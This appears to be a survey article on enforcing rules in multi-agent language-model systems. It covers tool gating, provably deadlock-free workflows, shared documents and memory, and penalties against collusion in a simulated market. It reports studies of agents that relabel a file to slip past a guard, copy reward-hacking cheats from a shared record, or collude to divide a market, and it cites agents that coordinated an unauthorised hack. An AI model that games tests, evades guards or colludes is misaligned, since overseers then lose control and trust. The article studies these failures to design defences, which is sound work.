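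The most important limitation is that no agent was looking for a way around the rules. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that they degraded, replaced or deceived the agents' minds, but never rewarded a capable agent for evading the institution. The results also come from a single simulated world and one language model.

The three researchers built the system they tested. Their company, Taniwha, sells an engine that gives AI agents beliefs, memory and trust, and it also sells tools that enforce rules on coding agents. The researchers did register most of their predictions before building the tools for the experiments, and they report that their central prediction failed twice and that the panel handled refusals better than the minds they had built. But outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiments to check the results, because the researchers have not released the necessary software.

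Even if the result is sound, it applies only to properties that the medium enforces. Marsden and colleagues contrast their study with GovSim, in which language models share a resource under fixed conditions. GovSim's outcomes collapse with weaker models because the environment enforces none of the outcomes it measures. Rules can still influence outcomes that the environment does not enforce. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the language-model agents the same and varied only the market rules, which changed prices, quantities, efficiency and how the gains were divided between traders.

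### A gap that some models find

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) comes closer to the missing test. In its simulation, a language model plans work for an organisation called Alpha and has a confidential file. It can send the file to a specialist inside Alpha or to a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. The rules forbid sending it to Beta without approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive content.

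Abdullah X counts attempted violations separately from realised ones. A detailed prompt and a guard that checked the file's original restriction both resulted in no realised violations in 384 episodes. The models never attempted a violation with the prompt, but they made forbidden attempts in 51 episodes with the guard, which blocked them all. In 44 of those episodes, the model then found a permitted way to finish the task.

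A weaker guard checked only the file's current label, which the model could change. In the 96 episodes designed to expose this gap, the guard let 22 violations through. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 committed four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. In one DeepSeek episode, the current label blocked the external route, so the model relabelled the file and then sent it, although its instructions did not tell it to look for a loophole.

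The gap appeared with every model, but a test with only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini would have made the weaker guard look perfect. The settlement has the same problem because it uses a single model. None of these four models is among the strongest available now, so the test is also weak evidence of what a more capable agent would find.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

Learned agents differ from specified ones in more than how people find out what they do. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that language models break three assumptions that classical coordination theory usually makes:

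- The same input always produces the same behaviour, as in Paredes García's framework. Language models sample their output.
- Messages have a fixed format. Language models exchange ordinary text, which only approximately follows the expected format most of the time.
- A message is either right or wrong. Among language models, meaning can drift over several rounds of messages, even if no single message contains an obvious error.

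A medium can deal with some of these problems more easily than others. Random behaviour doesn't weaken a guarantee that holds for every possible action, such as the budget law's. A medium can reject a badly formatted message, as AMELI's scene managers do, although the agent then has to try again. Drift is harder to deal with because agents can gradually come to mean different things by the same words while every message still passes all checks of its form.

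Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose treating coordination as a separate layer of a system. The layer's specification sets out the agents, the format of their inputs and outputs, who may send messages to whom, who decides what, when agents act, how the system combines their results, when it stops and how it handles failures. It describes agents only by their inputs and outputs, so a designer can change either the layer or the model and keep the other.

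They tested whether the layer's design predicts a system's performance. Keeping the model and tools the same, they compared five arrangements, including a debate, a pipeline and an independent ensemble, on 100 forecasting questions from prediction markets. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The scores ranged from 0.153 for the pipeline to 0.181 for agents that had to reach a consensus. None of the ten paired comparisons showed a significant difference, even before they corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment shows that coordination can be varied without changing the model or tools, but it is weak evidence that the arrangement predicts accuracy.

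Other results suggest that older theory still applies to much of what language models do in teams. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five language-model agents doing programming tasks. The law is a classical limit on how much faster several processors can finish a job. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on s processors, the speedup is at most 1/((1 − p) + p/s). For five agents, this is about 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel and about 1.7 when half of it is. More parallel work produced larger speedups, generally within this limit. Teams that divided up the work themselves also had problems familiar from distributed systems, such as conflicting changes to shared files. Mieczkowski and colleagues accept that the analogy has gaps, since the agents communicate in ordinary language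 and can fail by misunderstanding as well as by crashing.

Several of the new problems concern the medium's semantics. In the games of *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), most failures occurred because agents made different assumptions about shared conventions. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a set of team puzzles, agents tried to send messages that their teammates could not receive, even though the teammates' limits were explicitly described.

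The contents of a shared record can also change what a learned agent does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. The agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which work the system had accepted. With the same model and instructions, 4% of agents broke the rule when the record contained only honest work, and 94% did when it contained an accepted cheat.

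Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still broke the rule, possibly because a rejected entry still shows how to pass the faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Even when a medium correctly refuses an act, the refused entry can therefore encourage other agents who read it to attempt the same act. A specified agent responds this way only if its programmer wrote that response. Testing learned agents alone can miss the problem entirely, since most of the models Vaid tested seldom cheated when working alone.

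### Withholding tools from a model

Programming-language researchers have a well-developed method, session types, for describing the order of messages in a protocol, and a type checker can confirm before a program runs that it follows that order. Sikaroudi (2026) points out in *Concordat* that nobody can check a language model this way, so something has to enforce its side of the protocol while it runs.

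Concordat, his software library, does this by controlling which tools the model can use. A protocol has a set of states, and in each state the model receives only the tools allowed there. If it calls another tool, it gets an error message and the tool does not run.

Sikaroudi tested this with simulated airline customers. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and he instructed the customers to resist the first request for confirmation with words such as "just do it and stop asking". An agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs when the rule was only in its prompt, and made none with Concordat. Neither version broke the rule when the customers were cooperative, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

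The zero should be interpreted carefully, as Sikaroudi says. Concordat's gate and his count of violations use the same test, which looks for a word such as "yes" in the customer's latest message, so the count was almost bound to be zero. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's violations and the small drop in completed tasks when Concordat prevented them are more informative. The agent completed 105 of 128 tasks with Concordat and 112 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

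### Message sequence charts and what they prove

Concordat controls one model's side of a conversation. When several agents have to wait for each other's messages, a designer also needs to know that they will not get stuck. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a method that guarantees this whatever the models answer.

A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. Bollig and colleagues turn such charts into a small programming language. The designer writes one workflow for the whole group, and software derives a separate program for each participant, a step called projection. Two features make the language suitable for language models:

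- A call to a model, a tool or a person is an opaque action. It takes inputs and returns outputs, and the theory makes no assumption about how it arrives at them.
- Every choice and every loop has an owner, the one participant that decides which way to go. The owner then sends a control message to every other participant that the decision may affect.

One of their examples shows why the control messages are necessary. A Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the Planner sends it to a Reviewer, which sends a critique to an Orchestrator. Either way, the Planner sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator.

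Suppose the plan needs review, but the Executor finishes first. An Orchestrator that processes messages as they arrive would take the result before the critique, and the run could no longer follow the workflow. Under projection, the Planner tells the Orchestrator which branch it chose. The Orchestrator's program then waits for the critique, while the result stays in a queue until its turn.

Bollig and colleagues call a set of programs deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They prove this for every workflow in their language, by induction on its structure. In outline, participants never wait to send, because messages go into queues of unlimited length, and whenever a participant waits for a message, another participant's program includes sending it. Choices don't cause deadlocks either, because one participant makes each choice and informs the others.

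The difficult case is a workflow with two parts in sequence, because one agent may have started the second part while another is still in the first. The Zipper lemma shows that the agents can always complete the first part in a way that fits whatever they have already done in the second. Bollig and colleagues checked all their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

The models' answers do not affect the argument. An answer can change the content of a message or the branch that an owner chooses, but the proof covers every branch and any content. What the proof covers, and what it leaves open, is as follows:

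| Property | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| Every partial run can continue to a complete one | Yes |
| Every message in a complete run reaches its recipient | Yes |
| A complete run follows the workflow, for example with approval before a refund | Yes |
| Each call to a model returns an answer | No, the proof assumes it |
| The answer has the declared type, such as true or false | No, the proof assumes it |
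| Every loop ends | No, the proof assumes it |
| The computer gives every participant a turn to run | No |
| The answers are correct and the task succeeds | No |

A designer can add some of the missing guarantees in ordinary code. In another example, two language models independently judge whether a patient has sepsis, then exchange reasons until they agree. The first model's program runs the loop and stops it after a set number of rounds, provided that each call returns. If the models still disagree, the program reports "unknown". But nothing prevents them from agreeing on the wrong diagnosis.

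The guarantee also requires every participant to run its projected program. In ZipperGen, Bollig and colleagues' software, that program determines when to call the model and where to send its answer, so the model cannot skip a message. Someone else's agent could run a different program and never send its messages. A group of strangers would therefore also need something like Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers, and even those could not produce a missing answer. A model that can use its own tools within an opaque action can also do things that the workflow does not include.

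ZipperGen can also let a language model write the workflow while the system is running. ZipperGen checks the workflow before projection, so any workflow it accepts is deadlock-free. Bollig and colleagues tried this on an arithmetic problem that included a division, with the instruction that the whole result should be 0 if the divisor was 0. GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable workflow on the first attempt in all ten trials, and all ten ran to completion. Four gave the wrong answer, −10, because they replaced only the division with 0, not the whole result.

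## Shared documents and shared memory: language models as users of a medium

Bollig and colleagues' proofs cover the order of messages, regardless of what the messages contain. A shared document can come with a guarantee that its content ends up the same for every participant. That guarantee doesn't cover how agents interpret the text, and language models can interpret it in ways that nobody programmed.

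### How two copies of a document become the same

Programs that edit the same document from different places often each keep a copy, called a replica, so that they can write without waiting for the network. These replicas differ for a while, and the system needs a way to merge the changes (Preguiça, 2018, *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*). A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure with a built-in merge rule. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) defines CRDTs as guaranteeing that replicas with the same updates have equivalent state, even if the updates arrived in different orders.

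Suppose Ana and Ben each have a replica of the line `total = price`. Ana adds ` + tax` at the end of hers while Ben adds ` * 2` at the end of his. A typical CRDT for text merges the two edits as follows:

1. Every character has a permanent identifier, such as the writer's name and a running number.
2. An insertion refers to the identifier of the character it follows, not to a position in the line. Both insertions here follow the "e" of "price".
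3. The replicas exchange their insertions.
4. Because both insertions follow the same character, each replica applies a fixed rule to order them, for example alphabetically by writer.

Both replicas now contain `total = price + tax * 2`. The edits can arrive in any order because the rule uses only the identifiers. Neither writer needed a lock, and no character disappeared. But if the price is 100 and the tax is 20, Ana's version gives 120, Ben's gives 200, and the merged line, which neither of them wrote, gives 140. In Paredes García's terms, Adm contains every edit and U is the merge rule, which handles characters, not formulas.

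Replicas should keep only one of two conflicting edits to a single value, such as the name of the agent that holds a job. Under a common rule, "last writer wins", each write carries a counter and the writer's identifier. Every replica keeps the write with the higher counter and uses the identifier to break ties.

### Claiming work in CodeCRDT

In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), language-model agents write code in a document of this kind. An outliner agent writes the skeleton of a small web application, with gaps marked "TODO". Up to five agents then fill the gaps at the same time, and an evaluator agent checks the result. The agents watch the document instead of sending each other messages. Each one skips gaps that others have filled and picks up the names and types that appear in the code.

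To claim a gap, an agent follows four steps:

1. It looks in a shared table for a gap that has no holder.
2. It writes its own name there.
3. It waits 50 milliseconds for the replicas to merge.
4. It reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work, and otherwise it tries again.

Pugachev argues that at most one agent can succeed, because all replicas settle on the same winner. The replicas do eventually agree, but the argument also assumes that they have finished merging when an agent rereads the entry. Suppose updates take 45 milliseconds to arrive. Agent A writes its name at 0 milliseconds. At 40, agent B's replica still shows the gap as free, so B writes its own name. At 50, A rereads the entry, finds its own name and starts. B's write reaches A only at 85. At 90, B rereads the entry. If the tie-breaking rule favours B, it also finds its own name and starts.

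The wait is safe only if it is longer than twice the slowest delivery time, because a rival can still write until agent A's claim arrives, and the rival's write then has to travel back to A. Pugachev reports a delay of under 10 milliseconds when describing the tests, which makes a 50-millisecond wait long enough, but elsewhere gives a median of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200, which make it too short. Linda's `in` avoids the problem because removal is atomic, whereas CodeCRDT gives up atomicity so that no agent has to wait for a lock.

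The document accepts text from any agent in any gap, so even a valid claim is only a convention, like the "claimed" flag on the job board.

### Results from 600 runs

Pugachev tested six small programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each one 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times in sequence. The replicas converged in every run, and nobody had to repair a merge by hand. The effect on speed varied widely:

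| Task | In sequence (s) | In parallel (s) | Change in time | Change in amount of code | Change in time per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% | −15% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% | +6% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% | −25% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% | −35% |
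| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% | −52% |

Overall, parallel work took 13% longer. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns to the extra code and points out that parallel agents were faster per character in five of the six tasks. This is a weak defence, because several agents writing at once should produce characters faster, and nearly three times as much code doesn't help someone who wants a visualiser unless the extra code is useful. A language model graded the parallel code 25% higher on performance but 7.7% lower on code quality, and no human graders checked its scores.

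A manual inspection of 60 of the 600 runs found conflicts of meaning in roughly 5–10% of those inspected, or about three to six runs. In such a conflict, the text merges correctly but the code contains errors such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These cannot be rates on the same scale as the 5–10%, because the overall rate would then be at least 20%. They may be the shares of conflicts that occurred in simple and complex tasks.

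### Catching conflicts of meaning

Some of these conflicts are easy to detect with other tools. CodeCRDT's evaluator agent runs a type checker on the merged code, then fixes or flags any errors. Semenov and Aksenov (2026), in *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures*, propose detecting conflicts in the data structure itself. They object that CRDTs usually resolve conflicts without showing users. Their model records which operations depend on one another in meaning, so that the system can report a conflict and let users reconcile it. With suitable dependencies recorded, such a system could alert Ana and Ben that they had both changed the same formula, though they would still have to decide what the total should be.

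Agents can also produce a conflict without writing at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the flight for the 14th, even though every component has worked as designed. Language models are particularly prone to this problem because they take so long between reading and writing.

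A medium can prevent it by refusing a write if anything the agent read has since changed, much like the scheme Lin's team adopted. In Khan's tests, this added about 8% to the amount of text the models processed on one workload. Locking the data while the model worked increased the amount more, to up to 1.6 times the usual level with one model and 2.3 times with another. The medium has to make the check before the booking goes out, because it cannot reverse an airline purchase. A CRDT does not make this check, since it accepts a write however old the information behind it.

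### Claims that agents can override

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combines a shared folder of this kind with explicit claims. An agent calls a tool to claim a file, and the tool rejects the claim if another agent already holds the file. However, any agent can still write to any file in the folder. The medium therefore regiments claiming but relies on agents to respect claims.

One reason to use claims is that collisions become more likely as the number of agents grows. If two agents each pick one of five files at random, the probability that they pick the same one is 1/5. With four agents, the probability that at least two pick the same file is 1 − (4/5 × 3/5 × 2/5), or about 0.81.

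Cho and Lee tested several arrangements on a demanding task, a financial ledger, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model graded the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, merged afterwards | 0.46 |
| One agent | 0.54 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.58 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.59 |
| The same, with instructions and tools for claims and messages | 0.67 |

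The difference between separate folders and the full system was statistically significant, but the step from instructions to tools was not, so the table is only weak evidence of what the claims themselves contribute. The average score fell to 0.55 with three agents and 0.49 with four.

Agents did not always follow the convention. Across 65 runs, on average 11% of the changed files had no claim from anyone. Runs with writes to unclaimed files scored somewhat higher than runs without them, at 0.67 against 0.58. In one run, an agent corrected a line in a teammate's file that was blocking all the tests, then apologised in the shared log. A folder that refused such writes would have prevented the repair, which is the usual objection to regimentation. However, the correlation does not show that breaking the convention improved the work. These agents also shared a goal, and agents with competing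 owners would have more reason to override each other's claims for bad purposes.

### A scratch store that was secretly shared

Agents in these systems work in an openly shared document. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with a shared store when nobody tells them it is shared.

Each run has four agents and one store, where an agent can list entry names, read entries and write them. The prompt describes the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it can keep intermediate results, and does not mention other agents. Two of the agents have complementary halves of a calculation. In one run, an agent had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and report C_A times C_B. Its partner had the number for C_B and had to report the same product, so neither could get the answer alone. The other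 two agents had problems they could solve alone.

In that run, all four agents listed the store and found it empty. The partners saved 39 under "C_A" and 34 under "C_B". Each then listed the store again, read the other's value and submitted 1326, the correct answer. The other two agents both saved their results under "eighth_term", so one replaced the other's 52 with 77. The agent that had written 52 read the entry back, noted that 77 was wrong, and submitted 52.

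To check that the results did not depend on one piece of software, a second researcher from the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. The two researchers exchanged hashes of their designs and data before comparing outcomes, so that any later changes could be detected. But they did not strictly follow the planned order, and most of the original system's runs took place after its researcher had seen some of the second researcher's early figures.

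The table shows in how many runs an agent read another agent's entry, and in how many both partners submitted the right answer. The denominators differ because Abrahamsson and colleagues excluded runs with technical failures, mostly malformed replies.

| Model | Read another's entry: original | Read another's entry: rebuilt | Both answers right: original | Both answers right: rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
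| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few valid runs | 34 of 50 | too few valid runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
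| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The models with low rates had them because they mostly wrote nothing, which left their partners nothing to find, and not because they refused to read other agents' entries. In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, the agent went on to read it. When the researchers put the partners' values into the store in advance, all four models they tested, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, found and used them.

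A follow-up experiment, again in both versions, changed one thing at a time. Giving each agent its own store, with the same prompt and tools, reduced GPT-6 Astra's joint successes from 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other to none in either. Removing the words "check your workspace again before submitting" had nearly as large an effect. In both versions, the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, because agents looked at the store once, while it was still empty, and did not list it again after their partner had written. A tester whose prompt lacked this ordinary reminder to be careful would have almost entirely missed the agents' use of the store as a channel.

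The prompt described the store as "your own notes", but the agents in effect used it as a place to find results they had not produced. This does not show that they intended to communicate. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote to the store in every run even when it was private, as an agent keeping notes would. In the original version, only 21 of the 381 agents that read a partner's entry mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning. The task also made the entries easy to recognise by naming both C_A and C_B. When the second researcher used different wording, GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell to 13 of 50, although the model's reasoning setting also differed in those runs.

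When a norm forbids certain agents to exchange information, their access matters more than their intentions. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving agents separate stores unless they are meant to share, and recording who wrote each entry in any shared store. Separate stores are a form of regimentation, and they worked perfectly in the experiment. In a real system, complete mediation also requires finding every cache, folder and memory service the agents share, including those that nobody thinks of as a medium. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents at OpenAI coordinated a multi-day hack of the company Hugging Face on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

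### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents can also infer from a medium what its rules allow. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to make others cheat. The medium's rule conflicted with the written one. The record automatically labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including a faulty one, so it always labelled correct code "rejected" and successful cheats "accepted".

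In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence explaining this labelling, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not see it.

Other experiments started with a cheat in the record and changed one detail:

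| Change | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 96% | 88% |
| Removing the sentence about acceptance | 96% | 81% |
| Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| Adding that the record is for information only (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 80% |
| Adding that the test is known to be faulty (GPT-4.1) | 86% | 44% |
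| A warning in the team chat, with no labels in the record | 64% | 21% |

The audit line is particularly relevant to sanctioning because agents read in it that the system had caught and punished a teammate for exactly this act, and two-thirds of them still did the same. The agents were not explicitly threatened with a penalty themselves, so this is weak evidence about how they would respond to a fine of their own.

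Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which fits the evidence that cheating dropped when the label changed and that some agents cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The record also supplies a method, since it contains working code that passes a test honest code cannot. This would explain why about a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats.

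To test whether cheating can spread further, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Cheating did not spread to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

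Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spread in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, where they took passing submissions from agents that had learned to cheat in training and gave them to other models as examples. With ten examples of one type of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied cheats and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Resistance therefore seems to depend on the model version and the setting, so an operator can't infer it from the provider. A low rate can also mean that a model failed to recognise the cheat or could not carry it out.

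Hu and colleagues found that, on hard tasks, cheating could continue from agent to agent after the agent that first cheated had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating became more common, and the code came with increasingly persuasive justifications. Reviewing the code before delivery reduced cheating, but reviewers sometimes also rejected genuine solutions.

### Whether to show refused work to other agents

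Refused acts can spread this way only if other agents see them. A query dropped under the budget law never reaches another client, but a shared record may keep rejected submissions where teammates can read them.

The obvious precaution is to keep refused entries in a log for auditors and hide their content from other agents. Vaid leaves open whether this would stop the spread, and it would also prevent agents from learning from each other's honest mistakes. Showing agents only that refusals occurred may also do harm. When agents saw that six honest teammates' correct code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, even though they had seen no example of cheating. None cheated when the record was empty.

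Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before it is accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record. A medium that accepts entries at once and audits them later therefore has more to undo than one that delays acceptance, but the delay slows every agent waiting to build on the work.

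A shared medium can also promote an entry without labelling it. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a shared store whose search ranks messages partly by how often later messages cite them. The store rejects a message that cites something nonexistent or does not explain what each citation contributed. These checks cover only form, so a false finding with proper references passes them. The ranking is useful among cooperating agents, and Qi and colleagues found citations to be an effective proxy for quality. On a research benchmark, accuracy rose from 38% with one agent to 65% with sixteen. But citations raise a message's rank whether or not it is true, so a cheat that many agents copied and cited would also rise in the results.

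## A simulated market: published penalties against collusion

Most agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even after reading that a teammate had been penalised for it, but none of them faced a fine themselves. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested fines that reduce an agent's own profits. In their simulated market, language models run competing firms, and the norm is that the firms must not collude. They compared no rule, a written prohibition in the prompt, and a published system of warnings, fines and suspensions.

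### How two firms can divide a market without a message

The simulation uses Cournot's 1838 model of competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce and total output determines the price. The setting comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models collude in it without being instructed to.

Two firms can each make goods A and B. If they make Q units of a good between them, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Neither can make more than 100 units per round in total.

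Suppose first that the firms compete. In market A, firm 1 makes q₁ units, firm 2 makes q₂, and firm 1 earns (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁. This profit is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. Firm 2 has the higher cost, so its best output is q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both equations hold when q₁ is about 46.7 and q₂ about 26.7. In market B, the two firms' outputs are swapped. Economists call this outcome the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, because neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

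If firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B, each firm has a monopoly, and its most profitable output is 60 units.

| | Competition | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output of A | 46.7 | 60 |
| Firm 1's output of B | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

The firms can reach this division without exchanging messages because each sees past prices and market shares. They can also maintain it because each can retaliate if the other deviates. Firm 1 could also make 20 units of B and earn 2,000 in one round, 200 more than under the division, but firm 2 might respond by entering market A. If the two then competed as before, firm 1 would earn about 356 less in every later round than under the division.

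In one of Lin and colleagues' runs with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single producer, and neither firm returned to a market it had left. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, was about 73% of the competitive level. Another GPT-4.1 firm wrote a reminder in its notes to watch for retaliation.

### The three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gives six configurations. Each firm's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its long-run profit, up to 30 rounds of market history and the firm's own notes.

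In the first regime, the prompt contained no rules about competition. In the second, it contained a fixed notice that forbade firms to coordinate output, specialise while leaving other products to a competitor, or restrict output to raise prices. The notice mentioned possible monitoring, but violations had no consequences.

The third regime used a governance graph, which sets out the statuses a firm can have and the permitted transitions between them:

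| Status | Consequence for the firm | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Warning |
| Warning | A public notice, at no cost | Active, Fined |
| Fined | Loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 | Active, Credited, Suspended |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Active |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Active |

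The system publishes the graph before the first round in a machine-readable file called the manifest. The manifest also contains the fine rates, the waiting periods and a policy program that selects a transition for each kind of evidence.

A program called the Oracle opens cases based on market outcomes. It contains no language model and applies fixed thresholds to four signals: firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. Because the Oracle relies on the market's own records, a firm cannot trigger a case by filing a false report.

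A second program, the Controller, carries out the transitions that the policy program requests. It checks that the manifest declares the transition, that the firm has the right status and that no waiting period applies, then records the result in an append-only log. Each entry includes a hash of the manifest to identify the exact rules in force, much as Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers used a hash to identify a law. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, that this would let regulators inspect the rules without access to the firms' proprietary agents.

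### One case from evidence to restoration

Suppose that firms 1 and 2 divide the market as in the example. For firm 1, a case could develop as follows:

1. Firm 1 makes 60 units of A and no B for several rounds. The Oracle's thresholds for dominance and specialisation are exceeded, and it opens a case under the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently.
2. The policy program requests the transition from Active to Warning. The Controller checks and applies it, and the log records the evidence.
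3. Firm 1's next prompt contains a notice that it is under review until a certain round. The notice also gives the other firm's status and advises firm 1 to make both products.
4. Firm 1 carries on, and the Controller moves it from Warning to Fined. Its 60 units still go to market and earn 1,800, but the Controller deducts 35%, or 630. Firm 1 keeps 1,170, which is less than the 1,444 it would earn by competing.
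5. If the violation continues, the rate rises to 75% and then to 100%.
6. Firm 1 starts to make both products again. After two rounds of recovery, it earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine rate by one level. It then returns to Active through Credited. The graph also contains a direct route from Fined to Active for a firm with a clean record.

The system never rewrites the quantities that a firm chooses. AMELI rejected a trader's bid for 0 units, but here any production plan within the firm's capacity goes to market, and any penalty comes afterwards. Warnings and fines are therefore sanctioning. The exception is suspension, which is regimentation because a suspended firm produces nothing, whatever it chooses.

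### Results from 90 runs per regime

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run by how far it departed from the competitive outcome on two measures. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across products relative to its average. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an equal split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. In the example, a complete division of the market raises specialisation by 267%, from 0.27 to 1, and concentration by 86%, from 0.54 to 1. Either increase is enough for tier 4, "severe" collusion. Tier 0 means neither measure is above its competitive level.

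| | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Compared with no rule, the governance graph lowered the average tier by 1.28. The effect size, Cohen's d, was also 1.28, meaning that the difference was 1.28 times the typical spread between runs. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, and its results varied by model. The next table gives the average tier with no rule and how far each of the other regimes moved it:

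| Configuration | Tier with no rule | Change with written prohibition | Change with governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Fast | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |

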